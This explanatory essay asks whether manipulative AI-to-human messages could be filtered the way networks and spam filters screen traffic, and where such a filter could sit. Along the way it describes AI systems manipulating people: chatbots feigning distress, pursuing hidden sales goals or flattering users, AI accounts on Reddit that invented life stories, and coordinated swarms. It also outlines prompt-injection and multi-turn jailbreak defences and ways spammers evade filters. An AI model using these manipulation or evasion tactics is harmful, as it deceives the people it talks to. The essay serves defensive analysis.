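# Cognitive Firewalls: Can AI Messages to People Be Filtered Like Network Traffic?

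## What a cognitive firewall is and where the idea came from

A cognitive firewall is a proposed filter between AI systems and a person. It would screen AI-generated messages and label, slow or block those it classified as manipulative, much as a network firewall screens data packets and a spam filter screens email. An AI-to-human message is any text, speech, image or video that an AI system generates and a person sees or hears, whether or not the person asked for it. The proposal responds to the concern that AI systems can write to very many people at once, adapt to each of them and keep a conversation going for weeks, while people have little help noticing when a message is deceptive. How much a filter could help depends partly on how similar the problem is to network security.

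### How a network firewall works

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the data itself, and a header, which contains the addresses of the sender and recipient and a port number that identifies the program on the receiving machine the data is for. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines firewalls as devices or programs that control traffic between networks or machines with differing security postures.

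The oldest type of firewall, the packet filter, checks each packet's header against a list of rules and ignores the payload. It keeps no record of earlier packets, so it cannot link two requests from the same session. Stateful firewalls keep a table of open connections, with the addresses, port numbers and stage of each, and drop any packet that does not fit. For example, they drop a packet marked as a reply if nobody sent a request, even if its header breaks no rule.

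Application firewalls also inspect content. For example, they can catch an email with a type of attachment that the organisation forbids (Radack, 2009, *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls*). Some act as a proxy between an outside machine and an inside one. The outside machine connects to the proxy, and the proxy opens a second connection to the inside machine, so the two never connect directly.

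Every firewall also needs a policy for traffic that no rule mentions. A default-allow policy lets this traffic through, while a default-deny policy blocks it. NIST recommends default-deny because an organisation can list the traffic it needs and therefore loses nothing by refusing the rest.

### From packets to sentences

Much of this carries over to messages that reach people. The header corresponds to everything about a message except its meaning: the account or phone number behind it, the time, the number of similar messages from the same sender, and any provenance data (information that shows where a message came from and whether an AI made it). A filter can apply rules to these without interpreting the message. The connection table corresponds to the history of a conversation. A request for money may look ordinary by itself but suspicious after three weeks of flattery from a stranger,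 and a filter can detect this only if it has a record of the earlier messages. The proxy corresponds to an assistant that reads a message and passes on a summary, so that the recipient never sees the sender's own wording.

The comparison with network traffic is weakest for content inspection. A packet is harmful if it makes a machine do something its designers did not intend, and engineers can usually check this by sending the packet to an identical machine and watching what happens. There is no such reference point for people. Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI in Brussels, and Klein, a co-founder of the group Public AI, write in a newspaper essay on cognitive security that human cognition, unlike software, has no intended function, so it is much less clear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins.

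The sentence "this offer ends tonight" is useful information if the offer does end tonight, and a pressure tactic if the seller invented the deadline. A filter that reads only the words cannot tell the two cases apart. The effect also varies with the reader. Someone who has already decided to buy loses nothing by the false deadline, while someone who is anxious and short of money may lose a lot.

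The designer of a cognitive firewall may also never hear about the messages that got through, whereas an engineer who misses a network attack will often find out from the damage. Ginis and Klein observe that a theft of money is obvious to the victim, but people whose beliefs have shifted tend to justify the change afterwards, if they notice it at all.

Default-deny transfers badly as well. A parent could plausibly restrict a child's phone to approved contacts, but few adults could list in advance the ideas and strangers they will want to hear from. For most people the realistic policy is default-allow with exceptions, and its success depends almost entirely on recognising the exceptions. Network security offers limited guidance on how to do that. In their guide, Scarfone and Hoffman largely leave out email firewalls that block suspicious content, and they note that firewalls in general have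 become less effective because threats have moved from the lower layers of network traffic to applications.

### Three kinds of message

AI-to-human messages reach people by routes that call for different filters:

- **Unsolicited contact** covers emails, calls and direct messages that the recipient did not ask for. The costliest known example is probably the fraud against the engineering firm Arup. Steinhardt (2026), in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, recounts how scammers used real-time fake video to impersonate the chief financial officer and other staff on a call, and how a finance employee then wired them 25.6 million dollars in 15 transactions.
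- **Content in a feed** covers posts, videos, comments and advertisements that a platform selects for the user. There may be no attacker here at all. Ginis and Klein describe recommendation and advertising systems that learn over billions of interactions what holds attention, and shape beliefs as a side effect.
- **Replies in a conversation the user started** are what a chatbot or AI companion produces when someone asks it something. The system may simply be too agreeable, telling users what they want to hear. It may also have a hidden goal, meaning an aim that it pursues in the conversation without telling the user, such as selling a particular product.

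A stateful network firewall screens unexpected inbound traffic and allows replies to requests that came from inside the network. The same policy applied to AI messages would screen cold calls but allow chatbot replies. Yet a chatbot conversation gives an AI system the most time with a person and the most information about them, and the person usually trusts the chatbot enough to have started the conversation. A cognitive firewall that covered replies would therefore have to screen conversations its own user had started, which is a more unusual requirement for both the filter and the user.

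### Persuasion, manipulation and error

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people, hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in judgement instead of giving reasons they can weigh. A doctor who shows a smoker the survival figures is persuading without manipulating. But a chatbot manipulates a lonely user if it feigns distress whenever they try to log off, even if everything it says about the world is true. A cognitive firewall is meant to block only manipulation, because a filter that blocked all persuasion would also block honest arguments from teachers, doctors and friends.

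A filter can flag a harmless message as manipulative (a false positive) or let a manipulative message through (a false negative). A stricter setting generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. How bad this tradeoff is depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that are manipulative. If one message in a thousand is manipulative, a filter that wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred will raise about ten false alarms for every manipulative message, even if it catches every manipulative one.

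### From semantic attacks to cognitive security

The idea that an attack on a computer network might target the people who use it is older than modern AI. On 25 August 2000, the distribution service Internet Wire published a forged press release claiming that the chief executive of Emulex, a technology company, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. News services repeated it without checking. Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43, erasing about $2.5 billion of market value for a few hours.

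The security writer Bruce Schneier used the Emulex hoax to describe a third wave of network attacks. Physical attacks hit wires and machines, syntactic attacks exploit flaws in software, and semantic attacks "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content" (Schneier, 2000). Schneier credited the three categories to the military analyst Martin Libicki, and warned that digital signatures and other cryptographic checks would not be enough because the weak point was the reader. The essay also gives reasons to be cautious about having a machine do the reading. Computers are much more rigid than people about the input they accept and cannot look for corroboration, and the investors who lost most in the hoax were those with preprogrammed sell orders.

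Two years later George Cybenko and colleagues at Dartmouth College named such attacks "cognitive hacking" in the article *Cognitive hacking: a battle for the mind*. Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2003) wrote a longer treatment, *Cognitive Hacking*. On their timeline of the problem, conventional computer security works before anyone posts false information, by keeping intruders out, and the law works after a victim has acted on it. They wanted software to fill the gap by alerting users before they act on the information.

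A cognitive firewall could use several of their suggestions. They proposed checking the identity and track record of a source, comparing a news item with other reports of the same event, and looking for clusters of messages that agree too closely to be independent. They also noticed that checking claims one at a time can miss a patient deceiver who moves away from the truth in small steps, as the plot of a good mystery novel does, because no single step fails a credibility test. And they admitted that it is hard to draw the line between ordinary advertising and false postings that manipulate a share price, the same classification problem that cognitive firewalls face twenty years later.

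These proposals lacked a machine that could understand messages. By 2021, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, were imagining automated systems that would read most messages before their recipients did and report what effect each was meant to have. People disagreed from the start about whether such systems could keep pace with more persuasive senders.

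Writing on the subject multiplied in 2025 and 2026 under the name cognitive security. Yin and Heng, who direct a task force on the subject at Stanford, define cognitive security in *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI* as the protection of processes such as perception, reasoning and judgement from unauthorised access and hazardous influence. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, calls for formal models of attack and defence and for metrics of cognitive impact. Steinhardt, writing in May 2026, argues that AI safety researchers should take on the problem, citing chatbot users who developed delusions and children who took their own lives after chatbots encouraged them.

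Most of this literature proposes remedies other than a filter. Steinhardt recommends independent tests of AI systems, openness about how companies train them, and clearer liability law. Yin and Heng want a catalogue of the features of AI products that are easy to abuse, and Ginis and Klein want a shared registry of manipulation techniques, both modeled on databases of known software flaws. Such a registry would be useful to a cognitive firewall, which needs some description of what to look for, but Ginis and Klein also have other uses in mind.

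In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (April 2026), Schneier recommended K. Melton's scheme, which divides the mind and its social surroundings into five layers, like those of a computer system. Melton argues that most manipulation takes hold in a fast layer that interprets sensory input before conscious thought begins. If so, a warning beside a message the user has already read may come too late. Readers commenting on the post objected that comparisons between brains and computers tend to confuse more than they clarify, and that Melton is not a neurologist.

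### How persuasive AI is

There is evidence that AI systems are already good at changing minds, which strengthens the case for a filter. Ginis and Klein cite research in which GPT-4, an old model by the standards of late 2026, changed more opinions in debate than human opponents did. They also cite studies in which conversations with language models had a lasting effect in moving people away from conspiracy theories, and they add that the same systems can argue people into such theories just as easily. Yin and Heng describe a four-month field test in which University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments without anyone on the forum identifying them as AI, and the personalised ones scored far higher than nearly all human commenters on the forum's points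 system for persuasion.

The Zurich result is striking but hard to interpret, because the accounts posed as real people, with invented life stories fitted to what the AI had inferred about each user. In one case, the AI falsely claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape. The scores therefore reflect both the quality of the arguments and the effect of the lies, and a cognitive firewall is meant to stop only the lies. Ginis and Klein reason that newer models should be more persuasive because persuasive skill should rise with general skill in language and reasoning, as skill at finding software flaws did. That seems likely, but they infer it from a different ability rather than from measurements of persuasion.

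### Other systems with the same name

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) uses the phrase "cognitive firewall" for tools that help people resist manipulation. At least two technical papers from 2026 use it for systems that protect AI from people or from web pages.

*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a system that protects AI agents that browse the web for a user. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, for example in transparent text, and the agent may obey them. The system checks for hidden text on the user's device, sends what remains to a larger model that looks for manipulative instructions, and finally compares every action the agent attempts with a list of permitted sites and operations. In a test with 1,000 attacks, the checks on the device alone missed 86.9 percent of the attacks that relied on the meaning of their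 text. The full system let fewer than 1 percent of all attacks succeed.

*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects a chatbot from users who try to extract dangerous material from it. A second model reads the whole conversation and blocks a request if it finds a harmful aim, a false claim of authority or a gradual escalation. It then checks the chatbot's answer before release. In a test of 50 attacks spread over several turns, the system reduced the attacks' success rate from 30 percent to 2 percent. With Llama Guard 3, a widely known filter that judges messages one at a time, the rate was 36 percent.

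These results lend some support to the idea that a filter should remember the conversation. They provide little evidence about protecting people, because both systems guard an AI whose output can be checked before it takes effect. Lan and Kaul's system can stop a deceived agent when it tries to send data to a forbidden site, and the system from Guida and colleagues can withhold a dangerous answer after the chatbot has written it. There is no similar check between a person reading a manipulative message and believing it.

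## How email spam filters work, and how far the comparison holds

Spam filters are the closest thing to a cognitive firewall that already works. They read messages addressed to people and act on them before the recipient sees them, and most users accept this without much thought. But modern filters rely on much more than the text of an email, and chatbot conversations lack several of those other signals.

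### Checking the sender

Suppose a garden shop emails a discount offer to a Gmail user. Gmail checks whether the email really came from the shop's domain, the part of its address after the @ sign. It mainly uses three standards to do this. Under SPF, the shop publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and Gmail checks that the sending server is on the list. Under DKIM, the shop's server adds a cryptographic signature, and Gmail checks it against a key the shop has published. An email can pass both checks and still show a different domain in its From line, so DMARC requires the visible domain to match one that passed. DMARC also lets the shop publish instructions for handling mail that fails, such as rejecting it. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from every sender, and all three standards from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts.

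Passing these checks proves very little about a sender's honesty, because a fraudster can own a domain too. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes an email that posed as a Romanian bank and passed DKIM because the sender had signed it correctly with an unrelated domain. Authentication provides a stable identity to which a filter can attach a record of past behaviour.

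Gmail keeps such a record, or reputation, for domains and for the IP addresses of sending machines. Senders who share an IP address also share its reputation, so another sender's spam could harm the garden shop's. The rules are strictest for bulk senders, which Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines as those that send close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that reaches this volume once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Google tells bulk senders to keep their spam rate, the rate at which users report their mail as spam, below 0.1 percent and never to let it reach 0.3 percent. If the rate goes above 0.3 percent, Google won't help the sender with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. In November 2025 Google began enforcing its requirements more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections.

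### Scoring the content

The filter also has to check what the message offers. Early filters used hand-written rules, and the programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing them before giving up. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of Graham's spam but also flagged 1.2 percent of the legitimate mail, and stricter rules produced more false positives.

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, replaced the rules with word counts. Graham collected about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 legitimate ones, and counted how often each word occurred in each collection. The counts give every word a spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99. Graham counted each legitimate occurrence twice, which pushes the probabilities down and makes false positives rarer. A word the filter has never seen gets 0.4. When a new email arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are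 furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

$$p = \frac{\prod p_i}{\prod p_i + \prod (1 - p_i)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the spam probability of word $i$, and $p$ is the probability that the whole email is spam. For simplicity, suppose only three words in the shop's email count: "discount" at 0.9, "click" at 0.8 and "seedlings" at 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144. Multiplying their complements gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016. The result is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.016) = 0.9, the same as for "discount" alone, because "seedlings" exactly cancels "click". Graham treated an email as spam only if it scored above 0.9, so this one would just get through.

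"Seedlings" would score this low only for a gardener. Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, partly so that users could decide for themselves what counted as spam, and partly because spammers would struggle to tune a message to thousands of different filters. In Graham's own mail, the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for getting past the filter.

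The formula assumes that words are independent pieces of evidence and that spam and legitimate mail are equally common. The second assumption is tolerable for email. The security company Barracuda classed one in three of the 3.1 billion emails it analysed in January 2026 as malicious or unwanted, according to KBI.Media's *AI and Phishing-as-a-Service Drive Increase in Email Attacks, Barracuda Reports*. The same assumption could be badly wrong for manipulation. If one message in a thousand were manipulative, the evidence that gave a probability of 0.9 above would give less than 1 percent.

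Graham's formula also rarely produces a middling score. An email with eight words at 0.99 and seven at 0.01 scores 0.99, although the evidence is almost evenly split. SpamBayes, an open-source filter that grew out of Graham's essay, handles such cases better by running two statistical tests, one for how strongly the words point to spam (S) and one for how strongly they point to legitimate mail (H). It computes the score as (1 + S − H) / 2, which is close to 0.5 if both tests come out strong or neither does. By default, SpamBayes labels emails scoring below 0.2 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure" for the user to sort. A cognitive firewall would probably need the "unsure" label often, because one message can contain both a sound argument and a false deadline.

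Newer filters use far more capable models, but they still learn from labelled examples. In December 2024, Google reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam was blocking 20 percent more spam than before.

### The spam folder and user reports

Gmail can reject a suspect email outright or deliver it to the spam folder, where the recipient can still find it. The folder makes mistakes less harmful, but Graham pointed out that as a filter improves, people check what it caught less often, so false positives go unnoticed for longer.

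Users then correct the filter. If many people report the garden shop's emails as spam, the shop's reputation falls and Gmail becomes more likely to treat its next email as spam. If a recipient marks the email as "not spam", later ones should reach that person's inbox. These reports also give the filter a steady supply of free labelled examples from people who can usually tell at a glance whether they wanted a message. Google's language model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Google managed before.

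### How well filters perform

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. (Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or money.) A blocking rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of legitimate email wrongly blocked, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Independent tests measure both rates. In one that Răileanu and Luca ran for the security publication Virus Bulletin in the third quarter of 2026, Bitdefender's product caught 99.994 percent of spam with a false positive rate of 0.00 percent. Nine of the ten full products in the public results earned a certification. But those results leave out half of the products tested, whose makers chose private testing, so they may make the industry's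 filters look better than they are.

Mass mailings also dominate these averages. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites Barracuda figures showing that spear phishing, which is tailored to one recipient, makes up only 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 percent of data breaches. A filter that missed every spear-phishing email and caught all other phishing would still catch 99.9 percent of phishing emails. This is a serious caveat for a cognitive firewall, because the manipulation it is meant to stop resembles spear phishing much more than mass mail.

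### How spammers adapted

Spammers first responded to keyword filters by misspelling. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) gives "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" as examples. Filters that learn from examples cope well with this, because almost nobody writes "V1agra" in ordinary mail and the misspelling is therefore stronger evidence than the real word. Graham expected such filters to leave spammers with little more than a bland sentence and a link. That would sell badly, and spam was already a business with a response rate of 15 per million at best, so a further fall could make it unprofitable. (Proposals to charge senders for each email aimed at the same weakness.)

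Spammers also learned to add text that the filter processes but the recipient never sees. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million phishing emails, detected since April 2026, that contained invisible text about puppies, training and books alongside a visible offer of expiring rewards. In a filter that counts words, the harmless words dilute the suspicious ones. They can also mislead a language model that processes the email's source code without separating visible text from hidden text. But hidden text is itself suspicious, because it is far more common in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail, according to Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*.

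Another response was to move the harmful part out of the email. Răileanu and Luca describe a German payment reminder that contained no attachment, came from a properly authenticated domain and read like routine accounting mail. Its link led to a page that checked the visitor's browser and time zone before sending them on, so an automated scanner could easily find nothing harmful. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports on a newer kit that automatically tests scam emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they pass.

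### Spam written by AI

The best measurement of how much spam AI writes comes from Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They trained detectors to recognise AI-written text and calibrated them on emails from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, assuming that people had written nearly all of those. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 AI was writing 51 percent of spam, but only 14 percent of business email compromise, in which a scammer typically asks a senior employee for a payment. Both figures are more than a year and a half old, and the true shares are probably higher now.

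The attackers seem to have used AI mainly to improve their writing. The AI-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of one another, apparently to test which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, was not worried about AI-written spam as long as it remained text. The dataset consisted of emails that Barracuda had detected, so it provides little evidence about the AI-written emails that got through.

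Evidence on whether filters still catch such mail is mixed. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) cites an experiment by Afane and colleagues in which traditional detectors, including Gmail's filter, became substantially less accurate after a language model rephrased the phishing emails. But language models are also good detectors. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classified 381 emails with 97.25 percent accuracy and no false positives.

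The Virus Bulletin results are probably the better guide to everyday mail. By the third quarter of 2026, AI was very likely writing most spam, and the best product still caught nearly all of it, perhaps because rewording an email doesn't change the sender's reputation or the site it links to. Proofpoint's *2026* (2026), published in December, describes AI-assisted email attacks as much sloppier than warnings suggest. Proofpoint sells email security and would gain from alarm about these attacks, so its assessment is somewhat more credible.

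Personalised email is more worrying. Czybik and colleagues tested it on about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing awareness training. Language models running on the researchers' own machines searched the web results for each person's email address, built a short profile and wrote an email to match. On average, 10.0 percent of recipients clicked, compared with 3.9 percent for generic phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the generic version. Emails that people personalised by hand reached 24.2 percent, so there was room for better models to improve.

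Each AI-personalised email cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. The experiment measured clicks, not whether filters caught the emails, but it weakens Graham's economic argument. A filter can much more easily bankrupt a sender who needs a million deliveries to get 15 responses than one who gets a click from every tenth recipient.

### Spam compared with an AI conversation

Spam is easy to filter partly because it comes in bulk. Bulk senders leave many similar copies to compare, and they depend on servers and domains that defenders can block. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that criminals rent, accounted for an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. After Microsoft began to disrupt the service's infrastructure in March 2026, the volume fell by 92 percent, to 1.2 million in June. A chatbot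 conversation, by contrast, has only one copy, and it runs on the same servers as millions of harmless ones.

Spam is also unsolicited. Graham noted that convention limits what a stranger can say in a first email, so a sales pitch from an unknown address stands out. In a chatbot conversation, the user writes first and chooses the subject, and almost anything may be an appropriate answer. Advice to leave a job or lend money to a relative, which would be startling in a stranger's email, is ordinary when the user has asked about it.

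Most spam works only if the reader does something specific. SC Media (2026) reports that 78 percent of the email phishing attacks Microsoft detected in the first quarter of 2026 relied on a link. Graham called the message the spammer's Achilles heel, because spammers have to deliver their pitch, whatever else they disguise. Some scams can be detected from their text alone. In a Teesside University test with only 63 emails, a classifier based on writing style reached 96 percent accuracy, and markers of urgency were among its most useful clues. But a chatbot can gradually make a user more dependent on it, or shift their opinion of a politician, without a link or any urgency. A chatbot with a hidden commercial goal is easier to catch, because it eventually has to name the product.

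The largest difference is probably in how messages are labeled. Spam is mail that people do not want, so the recipient is close to the final authority on what counts as spam. In its FAQ, Google leaves recipients to decide whether a message is promotional. Even so, critics have accused spam filters of political bias. There is no such authority on manipulation, because victims who defend their new beliefs would never press a "manipulative" button. Others would press it months later, whereas Gmail calculates spam rates daily.

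The reports that did arrive would also be a skewed sample. Most would come from people who had noticed the attempt to manipulate them, so a filter trained on these reports would get better at recognising clumsy manipulation but might learn little about the skilful kind. Some reports would be false alarms from users who disliked an honest answer. A developer could pay trained reviewers to label conversations instead, but they would produce far fewer labels and might disagree with one another.

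### How much carries over to each kind of message

Nearly all spam-filtering techniques can be applied to unsolicited AI messages sent by email, because spam filters already screen unsolicited email. Even much of the fraud without links is crude. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed most of them to generic, low-effort messages. The techniques work less well against personalised messages, because each email is different and the sender may use a compromised account with a good reputation.

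These tools are much weaker outside email. Messages in Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, typically bypass the gateways where companies filter email and benefit from looking like a chat that a colleague started, according to a passage from Microsoft in KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*. Detected attacks on Teams rose by 19 percent from March to April 2026. Live calls are even harder to filter, because a filter has only seconds to act and cannot move a conversation to a spam folder. Sender checks might still help. In the Arup fraud, checking which accounts had joined the call might have exposed the impostors.

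Perhaps half of the email filtering methods are useful for content in a feed. A platform knows which account posted each item, can track that account's reputation, collects user reports, and can spot near-identical posts from many accounts, as an email provider spots a mass mailing. These methods work against networks of fake accounts and fraudulent advertisements. They do little when a feed shapes someone's beliefs by selecting items that are each harmless and from a reputable account. In that case no sender is to blame, and the platform that made the selection also has the best data for a filter.

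Spam-filtering methods help least with replies in a conversation that the user started. Authentication adds little, because the user already knows which company's chatbot they opened. Reputation could help people choose between chatbots, but it is too coarse to separate a manipulative reply from the millions of good ones the same model produces. Content scoring is still possible but lacks the labelled examples that made it work for email. Some design ideas transfer, such as the "unsure" verdict and Graham's personal filters. A personal filter could learn what is normal in one user's conversations and flag departures from it.

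Email providers find mass mailings by comparing mail across accounts, and a filter for AI messages could in principle compare conversations in the same way. Each conversation is unique, but a model with a hidden goal would probably pursue it with many users. If a chatbot steered thousands of people towards one brand, each conversation might look harmless, but the pattern across all of them would be clear. To find it, the filter would need access to a large number of private conversations, which the chatbot's developer has and a program on one user's phone does not.

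## Where a filter could sit between an AI and a person

A chatbot's reply starts on the provider's servers, travels over an encrypted connection and appears in an app on the user's phone. A post from an AI-run account also passes through a social media platform, and a scam call passes through a phone network. A filter could run at several points along these routes. Its position largely determines what evidence is available to it and who operates it. The operator matters because some operators would lose money by filtering well.

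| Position | What the filter can see | What it misses | Delay and privacy cost | Operator's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Whole conversations, across all its users | Messages from anyone else's AI | Some delay, no new reader | Avoids scandals, may lose usage and sales |
| Platform | Posts and accounts across the whole service | Encrypted private messages, and how a post came about | Almost none for a feed | Keeps users who hate spam, may lose engagement |
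| Device or browser | One person's messages, after decryption | Other people's messages, and the inside of many apps | Little of either if the model runs on the device | Good selling point, unless it flags the maker's own products |
| Independent third party | Whatever the user or the service shares | Everything else | Another company may read the messages | Good if users pay, worse if senders do |

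### Inside the AI provider's service

The company that runs a chatbot has the best evidence about it. Its servers process every conversation in full, along with any instructions that a business gave the model beforehand, such as an order to recommend a certain brand. Encryption doesn't hide any of this from the company, because the encrypted connection ends at its servers.

Delay is a harder problem, because chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter that approves only complete replies would make the user wait until the whole reply is written. A filter that checks the text as it appears avoids the wait, but it may recognise a manipulative reply only after the user has read half of it.

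The bigger problem is that users would have to trust the provider to filter well. A provider that earns money from advertising or long conversations would be filtering messages that bring in income, and users can't easily check how hard it tries. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) points out that a malicious provider could misuse its users' data or give them false answers, and that anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust the provider not to.

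A provider's filter also covers only that provider's own models. Rescorla considers guardrails, the limits that providers place on what their models will produce, only modestly effective. Rescorla also notes that sophisticated users can switch to open models, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. The scammers who impersonated Arup's chief financial officer would have had little reason to choose a service that screened their output. A provider's filter is therefore best suited to mainstream chatbots whose developers mean well but whose models flatter users or have picked up a hidden goal.

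A provider could also intervene earlier, during training. *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Skladany, 2025) proposes that lawmakers ban research on behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data. The ban would cover loss aversion, anchoring, herd behaviour, framing effects (how the presentation of a choice changes what people choose) and studies of how time pressure affects decisions. Skladany, a law professor, calls such bans "datarails". He argues that guardrails are nearly impossible to get right because they must catch every bad output, so it would help to train models on less material about human weaknesses.

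This ban would probably achieve less than Skladany hopes. Novels, sales scripts and online quarrels are full of flattery, guilt and false deadlines, and a model can learn these tactics from examples without being trained on papers about them. Recommendation systems learned what holds people's attention without psychology textbooks. The ban would also weaken cognitive firewalls. A model trained without any material on anchoring would be worse at explaining to a shopper why a crossed-out price is misleading, and it would make a poor monitor model (a second AI model that reads a conversation and warns the user or acts on what it finds).

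### On the platform that carries the message

A social media platform sees what every account posts, when it posts and who responds. It can score a post before it appears in any feed, so users notice no delay. It usually can't see how the post was produced, such as what instructions someone gave an AI. On a service with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, only the participants' devices can decrypt messages, so the operator can't read them, though it may still know who writes to whom and how often.

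Some platforms now let users reduce the amount of AI-generated content in their feeds. In November 2025 TikTok announced a setting that lets users see more or less of it. TikTok (2025) described this as a way to tailor the feed "rather than removing or replacing content", and TechRepublic's *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed* (2025) noted that users cannot turn AI content off completely. A month earlier, Pinterest had introduced a control that lets users ask for fewer AI images in categories such as beauty and art. Egbon (2026), in *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms*, reports that some sites have filtering tools while others require dedicated effort from the user.

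TikTok's setting can only work on videos that TikTok has recognised as AI-generated. The company requires creators to label realistic AI content, runs its own detection models and reads Content Credentials, a type of metadata that records how a file was made. It had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos this way when it announced the setting, according to The Daily Star's *TikTok expands AI transparency with new controls*.

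The number of labels is large, but so is the amount of AI video. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports on Kapwing's study of 10,742 TikTok videos. Kapwing, a company that makes video tools, classed 59 percent of what TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. New accounts have TikTok's default settings, so the study provides little evidence about how well the setting works for people who use it. But the defaults probably matter more, since many people never change their settings.

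In July 2026, TikTok said it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). In November, it released a tool that checks an uploaded image or video for TikTok's own watermark. The tool identifies only content made with TikTok's AI features (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*).

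All of these controls except the spam test sort content by whether an AI made it, which is a poor guide to whether it manipulates anyone. A user who turns the AI setting down will see fewer harmless AI-made cartoons about ancient Rome but just as many investment scams filmed by a real person.

The platform's incentives are mixed too. TikTok gave advertisers a newer AI model for making video ads in the same month as the watermark checker (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok updates its AI video ad tools*). Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users can't punish a platform for bots they don't notice. Platforms would still act if users began to leave in large numbers, but Schroeder and colleagues expect them to aim for a level of fake activity that keeps engagement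 high and the service stable, and that level may be well above zero.

### AI shields

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms offer users optional "AI shields" against swarms. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared aim while varying their tone, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. A shield would label posts that probably came from a swarm and briefly explain the evidence about their origin. Users could then choose to move these posts lower in their feed or hide them.

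The score would come from detectors that look for statistically unlikely coordination between accounts. For example, forty accounts that had never interacted might all start praising the same candidate within an hour. The detectors would not check whether the praise was accurate, which Schroeder and colleagues see as a major advantage because nobody has to decide what is true. But this also makes a shield only partly a cognitive firewall, because it could hide a sound argument that a swarm was spreading and would miss a single AI account that deceived one person over time.

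Real grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts, so a shield would sometimes flag real people. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate these campaigns' statistical patterns. They therefore claim only that detection would make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest scoring posts on the user's device, to protect privacy, and pooling anonymised feedback from users as an early warning system. Software with access to only one person's feed is unlikely to detect that forty accounts are acting together, so the platform would probably have to do most of the detection and send the results to the device. They acknowledge that a swarm's accounts could join the feedback system, approve their own propaganda and report legitimate opponents as fake.

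### On the user's device

A filter on a phone or computer sees messages after decryption, so it can work even on services whose operators cannot read their users' messages. Google's scam protection for Android is the main example, and it is probably the closest thing to a cognitive firewall that ordinary people already use.

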